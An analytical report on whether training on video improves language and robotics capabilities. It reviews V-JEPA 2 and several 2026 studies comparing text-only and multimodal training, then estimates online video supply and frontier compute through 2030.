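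The results are strongest where movement matters. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions such as pushing an object or pretending to pick it up, the frozen encoder with a small trained classifier scored 77.3%, while DINOv2, an image encoder of similar size, scored about 50%. Epic-Kitchens-100 tests whether a model can predict a cook's next action one second ahead from video. The correct action was among the model's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, against 27.6% for the previous best model. This test is the most similar to the silent repair, and the result suggests that a model can learn something about what people are about to do without any narration.

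Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score on six recognition tasks by only 1.0 point. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, longer training added 0.8, and longer and sharper clips added 0.7. The scores already averaged above 80%, so they may be a poor way to detect what the model learned from the extra footage, but they provide no evidence that it was short of video.

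To control a robot, the team froze the encoder and used the small collection of robot footage to train a 300-million-parameter network to predict how the representation would change after each movement of the arm. The robot then received a picture of the goal, used the network to predict the results of possible movements, and chose the movement whose predicted result was closest to the goal. In two unfamiliar laboratories, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

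The team also compared this with planning by generated video, using a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator trained on the same kind of robot footage. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took 4 minutes, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many possibilities. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out pixels, but the difference in speed is about what one would expect from it. The robot's abilities were still narrow. It needed intermediate pictures to guide it through the longer tasks, and moving the camera could make it misjudge directions.

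*V-JEPA 2.1*, by Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, describes the successor Meta released in 2026, an encoder with up to 2 billion parameters. Its training loss also covers the visible parts of the clip, which leads the model to keep more detail about where things are. The encoder scored 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and 40.8% on Epic-Kitchens-100, both only slightly better than before, but its success rate at grasping objects with a real robot rose by 20 points. The original encoder had apparently left out spatial detail that is needed for grasping objects but not for classifying actions.

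V-JEPA 2 can also answer questions about video when connected to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a benchmark about events and physical changes in short clips. The score shows that the encoder, which was trained without any text, produced a representation with enough information for a language model to use. But the questions were all about footage, and the language model had learned to reason from text before it was given any video.

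## Whether training on video improves general capability

A better test of whether video improves general ability is to train otherwise similar models from scratch with and without visual data, and compare them on tasks that involve no pictures. Researchers published three such studies in 2026, one with video and two with still images.

Most of these comparisons add visual data to a fixed amount of text, so an equal score on written tasks shows only that the visual data did no harm, not that it was worth the compute.

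### Adding video to a fixed amount of text

Tong and colleagues trained their main models, with 1.5 billion active parameters, from scratch, so none of the models' ability came from an earlier language model. Both models in the pair described earlier trained on 520 billion text tokens, and one also trained on 520 billion video tokens. The team trained other models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion visual tokens that included captioned images. For the model with video, they sampled footage at one frame a second, without speech or captions, and made each frame 256 tokens, so the video came to about 560,000 hours. By the 6ND rule, the text-only run took about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and each of the others took twice as much.

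The team judged language ability by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 13 means that the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely ones. The model trained with video had the best perplexity of all the mixtures on both tests, though it did slightly worse than text alone on the in-house notes, which were less like the training data. Captioned images from the web did more harm and gave the worst perplexity. A mixture of video, captioned images and robot navigation data was slightly worse than text alone.

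Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the captions. To measure how much captions differ from ordinary web text, they converted 100,000 samples of each into lists of numbers and measured the distance between the averages. It was 0.196 for the original captions and 0.286 for captions rewritten by an AI model. The rewritten captions also raised perplexity more, especially on the notes. Raw video avoids this problem because it adds no text.

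The network's design also helps explain why video did so little harm. Text and visual tokens share the attention layers but have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. The parameter counts imply that about 0.8 billion of the 1.5 billion weights used for a text token are never used for video. Perplexity was 15.93 when both kinds of token shared all the weights, compared with 15.13 with separate feed-forward layers. Separate weights protect language ability, but they probably also limit how much the model can learn from video that would be useful for text.

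The relative weight of the two losses matters too. In one test, the team adjusted the weights automatically during training to keep the losses balanced. This raised the model's score for following image descriptions from 0.570 to 0.612 but worsened its perplexity from 15.06 to 15.36. A developer who wants better visual output may therefore have to accept slightly worse text.

In a set of smaller runs, Tong and colleagues independently varied the amounts of text and image data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. More text consistently improved image generation, perhaps because the image tests start from written descriptions that the model has to understand. More images barely changed text prediction, with small improvements on web pages and slight losses on the notes.

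### What the same compute would buy as text

The 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP that went to video could have trained the same model on another 520 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that this would have lowered the model's perplexity by about 4%, or by about 7% if some of the extra compute had gone into making the model larger. These estimates are rough because the formula is based on different data and a different tokenizer. The gain is modest because the model had already trained on nearly 350 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio. But the gain would have applied to text in general, whereas video helped slightly on one test and hurt slightly on the other.

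Tong and colleagues also compared models at equal compute, and this result looks much better for visual data. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained on text and visual data had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text and 23.7 on the notes, compared with 13.6 and 23.8 for a text-only model. The mixed model did slightly better, and if the compute budget included the visual tokens, it did so with much less text.

The paper doesn't specify which tokens the language curves count, but they probably exclude visual tokens. If the count included them and they made up half the total, as in most of the team's other experiments, the mixed model would have had only half as much compute for text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that this would raise perplexity from 13.6 to about 14.6. Visual data would then have had to make up the whole difference, yet it barely changed perplexity in the grid of smaller runs.

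The results are consistent if the language curves count only the compute spent on text, as Wu and colleagues explicitly do in their own study. In that case the mixed model used about twice as much compute in total, and the comparison is more evidence that visual data does no harm. But among mixture-of-experts models, the text-only version did slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.0 against 12.3 for the mixed one.

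### How much extra compute a mixed model needs

Wu and colleagues estimated how much more compute a model needs to match a text-only model's loss on text when part of its training data is multimodal. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from captioned images and illustrated documents, and included both pieces of images and the accompanying text. The models had no separate vision encoder, and the loss covered only the text.

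For each mixture, the team found the lowest text loss that any of the models reached at a given level of compute. It then fitted these losses with the formula

L = E + (K/C_text)^β

where C_text is the compute spent on ordinary text. E and β are the same for every mixture, while K varies with r, the number of multimodal tokens per text token. A smaller K means that the model needs less text compute to reach the same loss.

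Suppose that a text-only run uses compute C₀. A mixed run reaches the same loss when K/C_text has the same value, so it needs text compute of

C_text = Γ × C₀, where Γ = K(r)/K(0)

The mixed run also has to process r multimodal tokens for every text token. Its total compute is therefore

C_total = (1 + r) × Γ × C₀

For r = 0.3, Wu and colleagues estimate that Γ is 0.899. If the text-only run uses 100 units of compute, the mixed run needs 89.9 units for text and 27.0 for multimodal data, or 116.9 in total, which is 16.9% more.

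| Multimodal tokens per text token | Γ | Extra compute to match the text-only loss | Value of a multimodal token, in text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% | 0.37 |

The last column, calculated from Γ, shows how many text tokens would lower the text loss as much as one multimodal token does. With r = 0.3, adding multimodal data raises compute by 30% but lowers the text loss only as much as 11% more text would, so each multimodal token is worth about 0.37 text tokens on average. The value of each added token falls faster than this average, and those added between r = 0.2 and r = 0.3 were worth only about 0.2 text tokens each.

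Wu and colleagues emphasize that a mixed model needs less extra compute than the multimodal data adds. A developer who increases the compute budget by 30% to include this data will get slightly better text prediction than before. But using the same increase for text would have improved text prediction more, because every exchange rate in the table is below 1.

The rule is also hard to apply to a leading model. With r = 0.3, it implies about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP of extra compute for the example budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but that budget is more than 100 times the text compute of the study's largest run. The rule does not cover models trained on equal amounts of text and visual data, such as Tong and colleagues'.

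### Benchmark scores at equal compute

Loss on text can miss changes in what a model is able to do, so Wu and colleagues also tested the models on 16 written benchmarks. These cover subjects such as mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and common sense. The team tested the 3-billion-parameter models after every 25 billion tokens, which makes it possible to compare them at the same total compute:

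| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text tokens in the first 250 billion | Average score after 250 billion tokens | Average score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 billion | 44.77 | 44.77, after 250 billion |
| 0.1 | 227 billion | 44.48 | 45.50, after 275 billion |
| 0.2 | 208 billion | 44.09 | 45.21, after 300 billion |
| 0.3 | 192 billion | 44.42 | 46.03, after 325 billion |

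After 250 billion tokens, the text-only model scored higher than all three mixed models, but by less than 0.7 points. A model's score can change by at least that much from one test to the next. For instance, the average score of the model with r = 0.1 barely changed between 225 and 250 billion tokens, then rose by a full point over the next 25 billion.

Replacing nearly a quarter of the training tokens with multimodal data made little difference to scores on these tests. The final scores seem to favour the mixed models, but those models trained for longer. The text-only model gained about 2 points between 175 and 250 billion tokens. If it had kept improving at a similar rate for each proportional increase in data, it would have scored about 46.3 after 325 billion tokens, almost the same as the best mixed model.

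Wu and colleagues report a gain on written spatial puzzles from SpatialEval, a test that includes mazes and maps described in words. At the end of training, the text-only model scored 35.95 and the model with the most multimodal data scored 41.43. However, the text-only model had scored 40.28 only 25 billion tokens earlier. Averaged over the five times they were tested between 150 and 250 billion total tokens, the text-only model scored 37.4 and the multimodal model scored 38.6. By this average, the gain at equal compute was about 1 point, compared with more than 5 at the end of training.

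### Replacing the images with padding

Adding multimodal data gives a model both new images and new text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two in *More Than Seeing* by training two models at each of the same six sizes. One was trained on text and images, and the other on the same text in the same order, with a meaningless padding token in place of every piece of an image. The padding took up as many positions as the images, so the two runs used the same compute and differed only in image content.

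Removing the pictures had almost no effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. Across the model sizes and compute levels tested, the difference in loss ranged from –0.095% to +0.128% and averaged –0.006%. Average scores on 15 written benchmarks were also similar. The models with images did better in programming, general understanding and common sense, so the models with padding presumably did better on some of the other subjects.

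This changes how to interpret the exchange rate of 0.37. The two studies used the same mixture of 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. If removing the pictures leaves the text loss unchanged, the improvement from multimodal data must have come almost entirely from the words in the captions and documents, and the pictures added almost nothing to the prediction of ordinary text. Tong and colleagues found that captions could also cause harm, so in both studies the accompanying text affected language ability more than the images did.

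As expected, the pictures did help the model predict the text that came with them. Without the pictures, the loss on this text was 3.35% higher at the lowest compute level and 8.09% higher at the highest. The fitted gap grows as compute to the power of 0.256, so ten times the compute makes it about 1.8 times as large. Larger runs therefore gain more from each picture, but the gain is in understanding pictures and the words around them.

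### Spatial reasoning from text

The padding experiment also provides the best evidence that visual training can improve a skill that doesn't require visual input. Wu and colleagues tested the models on 15 sets of spatial problems, divided into six groups and written entirely in words. In some problems, the model must work out which object a traveller reaches after several turns. In others, it must plan how to stack blocks. Each model answered every question four times.

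The largest model scored 44.25% with images and 39.87% with padding, a gap of about 4.4 points. Images helped at five of the six sizes, with gaps of 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters and about 1.2 points at both 590 and 874 million. Model size had a much larger effect. Scores with padding rose from 15.10% at 71 million active parameters to 39.87% at 3 billion, without any training on images.

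Images helped mainly with certain skills. Averaged over the training of the largest model, they added 2.9 points for locating objects, 3.0 for navigation and 5.2 for planning. For spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average effect was within 0.6 points of zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that pictures help most when a model has to keep track of an arrangement or update it step by step, but they don't claim to have shown how this happens. The pattern doesn't fit the usual argument for visual data very well, because one would expect pictures to teach physical common sense. However, the test of that skill used everyday questions that a model can often answer from what people have written.

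In Blocksworld, the planning test, the model receives a list of loose blocks and the order in which to stack them into a tower, and every move must be legal. The largest model with images solved 27.6% of the problems, compared with 21.0% for the model with padding. For towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the rates were 16.6% and 13.0%. No model with images and 590 million or fewer active parameters built a tower that tall.

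For one ten-block tower, the model with images gave a complete 18-move plan in all four attempts. In its only printed attempt, the model with padding stacked three blocks, two in the wrong place, and stopped. This difference was common. The model with padding produced 1,121 plans that followed the rules but missed the goal, and nearly three-quarters of these had too few moves to reach it. The model with images produced 523 such plans, of which 44% were too short. However, it broke the rules about twice as often, in 882 attempts against 427, often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top, so images apparently helped it work towards a whole tower without teaching it how blocks behave.

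A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers read 96 solutions from models of all sizes and found 27 with accepted answers. Only 13 of those 27 contained a fully consistent derivation, and 9 contained serious errors. The sample is too small to measure how often this happens, but the errors are a reason to be cautious about gains of a few points.

Even so, images may have been a good use of compute for this kind of problem. Filling all the multimodal positions with ordinary text would have given the model 30% more text. Between 25 and 325 billion tokens, the spatial score of the largest model with padding rose by 19 points, or about 5 for each doubling of the training data. At that rate, 30% more text would have added about 2 points. Images added about 1.8 points over the course of training, according to the averages for the six groups, and 4.4 by the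 end. They therefore helped about as much as the extra text would have on average, and about twice as much by the end.

This estimate is fragile. It relies on one training run with images and one with padding, and the score may not rise evenly with each doubling. The researchers also chose the tasks because pictures seemed likely to help. But this is the only comparison in the three studies where the exchange rate for a written task could plausibly be above 1.

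### Visual questions and robot navigation

Video has a clearer benefit for visual tasks. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixtures beat the model trained on questions alone. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison shows which data improved performance more for the same compute.

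Plain text also beat the extra questions, so the benefit isn't unique to video. Repetition may be part of the explanation. Elsewhere, the study uses a collection of about 7 million questions. If these runs drew on the same collection, 100 billion tokens would be about 14,000 per question, so the model would have seen each question and its image many times. Almost any new data might be better than more repetition. The benchmarks also used still images, so they didn't test whether the model had learned anything about movement.

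Adding 520 billion visual tokens to the same amount of text again made the model better at answering questions about images than a text-only model, after both had received the same final training on questions. However, Tong and colleagues found that captioned images were essential for this ability, and that the full mixture of video, captioned images and navigation data worked best. Raw video helps as part of that mixture, but it doesn't teach a model which words describe what the video shows.

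The team's navigation test is closer to robotics. The model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as numbers in ordinary text, and predicts the next view. To plan a route, a program samples 120 two-second sequences of eight movements each. The model predicts what the robot would see during each sequence, and the program compares the last predicted frame with a picture of the goal. The program then averages the five best-matching sequences into a plan, which the researchers compare with the route the robot actually took.

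Tong and colleagues trained a model on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling this to 100 billion moderately reduced its navigation error. For the same compute, replacing the second 50 billion with general data reduced the error more. Video without text gave the largest improvement, but captioned images and even text also helped.

In another experiment, the team kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance was already competitive at 1%, or 2 billion tokens, and larger shares added almost nothing. This shows that a robot may need little specialised data after broad training. Because every model also trained on general video, the experiment can't isolate how much of the benefit came from video.

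These tests used recorded routes, so the model never had to recover from its own mistakes or avoid hitting anything. V-JEPA 2 controlled real robot arms, but its comparison with Cosmos can't isolate the effect of video because both systems had trained on large amounts of it. A more direct experiment would be to train the same robot controller with and without video pretraining, on the same robot data, and count how often each version succeeds in unfamiliar places. The navigation results suggest that video would help, but not by how much.

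### Small models and slow video

All the models in these studies are tiny compared with leading ones. Tong and colleagues' run with video used about 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Grok-3 used roughly 50,000 times as much. That is too far to extrapolate safely, and the benefit of visual data could grow or shrink with scale. Images became more useful for predicting the words around them as compute increased, and training with pictures gave the largest model the biggest advantage on spatial problems. But the models trained without pictures also became much better at spatial problems as they grew. A leading model trained on tens of trillions of words may already have learned most of what the small ones learned from pictures.

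The video was also sampled at only one frame a second, so a cup might be on the table in one frame and in pieces on the floor in the next, leaving the model little information about the fall. The model could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, enough for about 16 frames, so it couldn't connect events more than about 16 seconds apart.

Tong and colleagues also used a pretrained vision encoder, SigLIP 2, which stayed frozen and turned each frame into tokens. The encoder had learned from images paired with text, so although the main network was new, its video input already reflected earlier training with language. Raw pixels gave similar results for language but worse ones for generating images, so the choice of encoder probably matters less for the effect on text than for the effect on vision.

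The two studies by Wu's group used no video, and their models weren't trained to predict the images. *More Than Seeing* shows that a model trained only to predict words can learn something about space from pictures. It doesn't test whether a model would learn more by predicting how a scene changes, which is the main reason for using video instead of photographs.

None of the three studies tested video together with its speech. Tong and colleagues removed the words from their footage and did not train on documents that mix text and images, which they left for later work. A repair video in which the mechanic explains each step might teach a model more than the pictures and the transcript would separately, because the words indicate which movements matter. To measure this, a developer would need to compare a model trained on narrated video with one trained on the transcripts and, with the remaining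 compute, on other text. The transcripts of Tong and colleagues' 560,000 hours of video would have been at most about 6 billion tokens, leaving more than 98% of the video's compute for other text.

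## What a video-heavy frontier training run would require by 2030

Tong and colleagues' 560,000 hours of footage total about 2 billion seconds, or roughly 0.02% of the video online. A leading model in 2030 could train on far more. Whether its developer ran out of video or compute first would depend mostly on the model's size and how many tokens the developer made from each second of video.

### How data needs grow with model size

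Researchers estimate the best amount of data for a large model by finding it for several small ones and extending the trend. Tong and colleagues did this with the equal-compute (IsoFLOP) method, which Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. They fixed a compute budget and split it differently among models of several sizes. With 10²⁰ FLOP, for instance, a model with 300 million parameters can train on 56 billion tokens, and one with 3 billion on 5.6 billion. The loss is lowest at a size somewhere in the middle of the range. The team fitted a parabola to the losses, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and repeated this at other budgets. They then fitted power laws to the results:

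N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters (N) times training tokens (D). The exponent for parameters, a, was 0.47 for language and 0.37 for vision, and the exponent for tokens, b, was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. With ten times the compute, the best language model therefore has 3.0 times as many parameters and is trained on 3.4 times as many tokens, while the best vision model has 2.3 times as many parameters and is trained on 4.3 times as many tokens.

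A model that handles both has only one size, so the useful comparison is between the amounts of data that suit a given N. Eliminating C from the two power laws gives

D ∝ N^(b/a)

The exponent b/a is about 1.13 for language and 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of visual to text data grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. The ratio is about 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and about 51 times as high at 1 trillion.

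These figures are multiples of whatever ratio is best at 1 billion parameters. If a model of that size should train on 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion visual tokens, the trillion-parameter model would need about 48 trillion text tokens and 2.5 quadrillion visual tokens. By the 6ND rule, training would take 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the text and 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the visual data. The developer would have to either train the model on too little visual data or pay for a run about fifty times larger than the text alone would require.

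The factor of 51 is very sensitive to the exponents. If b for vision were 0.61 instead of 0.63, the factor would be about 20, and if it were 0.65, about 150. Tong and colleagues measured the visual loss on captioned photographs, so the exponent may be different for video. Their largest compute budget was 10²¹ FLOP, about 15 million times less than the visual part of the trillion-parameter run.

In mixture-of-experts models the gap was smaller, with b at 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The same derivation gives a ratio that grows as N^0.34, or about 5 times at 100 billion active parameters and 10 times at 1 trillion. Tong and colleagues present this as a way to reconcile the two kinds of data, but the ratio grows more slowly only because these models need more text. They also need slightly more visual data. Starting from the same 20 billion tokens, a model with 1 trillion active parameters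 would need over 400 trillion text tokens, which is most of the text on the indexed web.

Other researchers have found very different exponents:

| Study and data | Data exponent b | Growth in the best number of tokens from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, language | 0.53 | 2,400 times |
| Tong and colleagues, vision | 0.63 | 130,000 times |
| Tong and colleagues, language, mixture-of-experts | 0.59 | 21,000 times |
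| Tong and colleagues, vision, mixture-of-experts | 0.64 | 220,000 times |
| Wu and colleagues, language | about 0.35 | 41 times |
| Wu and colleagues, images with text | 0.31–0.38 | 24–67 times |
| *HunyuanVideo*, first stage of video training | 0.63 | 160,000 times |
| *Chimera*, video | 0.44–0.47 | 230–460 times |

Wu and colleagues found that the data exponent for images with text rose from 0.314 to 0.378 as the share of multimodal data increased. Their results imply that the best ratio of multimodal to text data would change by less than a factor of two as models grow from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One reason for the disagreement is that their loss covers only words, so the exponent describes how much data a model needs to predict the text around a picture rather than the picture itself. They also took many of their loss measurements partway through longer runs, a practice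 that Hoffmann and colleagues had criticised for favouring large models.

The results for the two video generators also differ, although their developers trained both to remove noise. Tencent's formulas for *HunyuanVideo* have the advantage of giving absolute amounts. For a trillion parameters, they yield about 1.8 quadrillion video tokens and 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The token count is close to the 2.5 quadrillion visual tokens above, but this is partly luck, since that estimate started from an assumed 20 billion tokens. The calculation also extends the formulas to about 150,000 times the compute they give for Tencent's own 13-billion-parameter model. *Chimera* would also have to be extrapolated a long way, since even Movie Gen, the largest of the well-documented generators, has only 30 billion parameters.

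A developer planning a run for 2030 can't look up how much video a trillion-parameter model needs. A few quadrillion tokens is a reasonable figure to compare with the supply of video, but the optimal amount could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### How much video and text there is

Estimates of online video usually start with YouTube. In 2024, Epoch AI multiplied 14 billion YouTube videos by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds. It estimated that the whole internet has around 10 trillion seconds of video. The 14 billion figure comes from a project that estimated YouTube's size from a random sample, which the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure described in *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023).

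A newer count by the research firm Omdia found 29 billion YouTube videos at the end of 2025, with a total length of 280,000 years, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). That is 8.8 trillion seconds, so the number of videos has doubled since the earlier figure while their total length has hardly changed. Shorts, which last up to three minutes, explain some of this because they make up over 90% of new uploads, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade publication.

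But Shorts can't explain all of it. If both totals were right, the 15 billion additional videos would average only 15 seconds. One ten-minute video in every twenty uploads would alone raise the average above 30 seconds. The two estimates probably differ in method, and the stock of video has probably grown by more than they suggest. Even so, both support a total of around 10 trillion seconds.

An older Epoch AI estimate was considerably higher. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the stock of video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion text tokens, or 45 trillion seconds at its rate of roughly 30 tokens a second. TikTok is unlikely to account for much of the difference. If the 34 million videos people uploaded to it each day in 2024 averaged 30 seconds, they would add less than half a trillion seconds a year.

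For text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web contains about 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of text each. At about 4 bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Repeating the best text partly makes up for the reduction, because several passes over the same data can be worth as much as one pass over up to five times as much data. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

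They gave an 80% chance that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. In an earlier version of the paper, they had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed the date mainly because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and scientific papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once.

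Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, kept much the same window. It also noted that the date might move later again because developers are shifting compute to reasoning training, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems and needs little human writing. DeepSeek's R1 turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training data.

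In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that adding images and video to text could plausibly triple the available training data and allow training runs ten times larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, model size grows in proportion to data, so training compute grows with the square of the data. However, Epoch's central figures imply a smaller gain. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video would add 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion of text, allowing a run about 3.5 times larger. Adding only the video would allow a run about twice as large.

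By 2025, the estimated increase in data had become tenfold or more. This seems to reflect a different assumption about tokens, since *AI in 2030* bases its estimate on existing ways of tokenising images and video. At 256 tokens a second, the same 10 trillion seconds become 2.6 quadrillion tokens, five times the text on the indexed web, though the amount of footage is unchanged. Epoch AI adds the condition that training on this data would have to improve valuable capabilities to a similar degree, and the experiments with small models leave that in doubt.

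### One pass over all online video

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on all 10 trillion seconds once. Each token takes 6 × 10¹² FLOP. The total then depends on which of the token rates in use the developer chooses:

| Tokens per second | Source of the rate | Total tokens | Training FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Epoch AI's central guess | 220 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 26 days |
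| 100 | Gemini's default | 1 quadrillion | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 4 months |
| 256 | Tong and colleagues | 2.6 quadrillion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 10 months |
| 4,608 | *Movie Gen* | 46 quadrillion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 15 years |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The times in the table assume 40% utilisation.

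The pass that needs the least compute is well within reach today. It would take less than three times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The pass that needs the most would take about 550 times as much as Grok 4, before counting attention. For 16-second clips and a model with a width of 22,000, attention would raise the total from 2.8 × 10²⁹ to about 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, based on Yin and colleagues' formula.

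Storing and reading the footage is less of a problem than it may sound. At 0.2 megabytes per second of video, all the footage would take up about 2 exabytes, a thousand times as much as the text of the indexed web. Reading it over 100 days would require about 230 gigabytes a second, less than a thousandth of the bandwidth that Epoch AI expects between data centres that train a model together.

The number of parameters matters as much as the token rate. A model with 100 billion active parameters could process the footage at 256 tokens per second of video using 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth as much.

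### How much compute a developer could have

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Electricity was the tightest constraint. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training. Chip supply would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. These limits are the same for video and text.

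Later figures fall both below and above the earlier estimate. *AI in 2030* projects a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier estimate, based on growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's current estimate of growth since 2020 is higher, at 5 times a year, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. Continuing at that rate from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, gives 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. That result may be too high, because Grok 4 is the largest known run and could lie above the trend.

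The supply of chips is growing much more slowly. *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. A recent item in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts one-year growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times. Training runs can grow faster than this only if developers use a larger share of the world's chips or train for longer.

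Leading training runs could still take a larger share of installed capacity. *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run uses about 2.5%, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis suggested that the best-supplied developer could put about 26% into one run. If the compute used in leading runs grows 5 times a year and installed capacity grows 2.5 times, the share doubles each year and reaches 26% in a little over three years, around the start of 2029. After that, growth at the top companies would depend on how fast the total supply expands, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues more generally.

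Longer training runs may offer less room for growth. Epoch AI found that the length of leading runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are unlikely to make economic sense. It expected developers to reach this limit around 2027. *AI in 2030*, however, mentions reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. If training time stops growing and the other trends continue, annual growth in training compute falls from a factor of 5 to about 3.6.

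The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* derives almost the same growth rate from hardware. It compares the roughly 24,000 A100 chips used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Total computing speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. The Abilene site could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The post predicts that growth will slow after 2028.

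Construction time can also hold developers back. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and cites Meta's Hyperion, then due in late 2029 or 2030, as an even slower case. Hyperion is now a weaker example, because *Trends in AI* expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% utilisation, that capacity could complete a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, about the size runs would reach by then if they grew 3.55 times a year from Grok 4.

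If that rate continued to the start of 2030, the largest run would use 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If runs grew only as fast as chip sales, it would use 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore still looks reasonable, but it requires developers to keep taking a larger share of the world's chips for several more years.

### When video runs out before compute

Suppose that the developer of the trillion-parameter model spends half of its compute on video, as Tong and colleagues did. The highest token rate at which it could process all the footage once is

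r = ½C/(6NS)

where C is the compute for the whole run, N the number of active parameters and S the seconds of video. Below this rate, the developer runs out of new footage before it has spent its compute. Above it, compute runs out first.

| Assumption about 2030 | Compute for the run | Highest rate for one pass over all video |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5 times a year from Grok 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 260 tokens a second |
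| *AI in 2030* | 10²⁹ FLOP | 830 |
| Growth of 3.55 times a year from Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,250 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 projection | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,670 |
| Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5,800 |

At the token rates of models that only read video, the developer would have enough compute to train on all the footage in every case, though barely enough at 256 tokens a second if growth is slow. At Movie Gen's rate, it could complete one pass through the footage only under the fastest growth assumption, and only if the compute for attention is left out. Under Epoch AI's 2024 projection, it would get through about a third of the footage at that rate.

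Filtering makes a shortage of video more likely. The estimates of usable data come from text, where FineWeb, a collection of web pages, discarded about 85%. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for video. If a fifth of the footage were worth keeping, 2 trillion seconds would remain, and every rate in the last column would be five times higher. Movie Gen's rate would then fit within the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, with about 45% of the video budget left for attention or further passes.

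At Gemini's default token rate, one pass over the filtered footage would take only 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 1% of the run's video budget. Five passes would take 6%, and using the whole budget would require more than 80. If video behaves like text, the model would by then be learning almost nothing new from each pass. For video to take up half the run, the developer would have to use a higher token rate or a much larger model.

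A developer could filter much more severely by keeping only the most-watched videos. Omdia found that the top 1% of YouTube videos by views receive 91% of viewing time. If they are of average length, they contain about 88 billion seconds, and processing them with the trillion-parameter model would take 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP even at Movie Gen's rate. However, popularity is a poor guide to what a model can learn from, and this filter might discard a clear demonstration of how to rebuild a gearbox while keeping a hit song's video.

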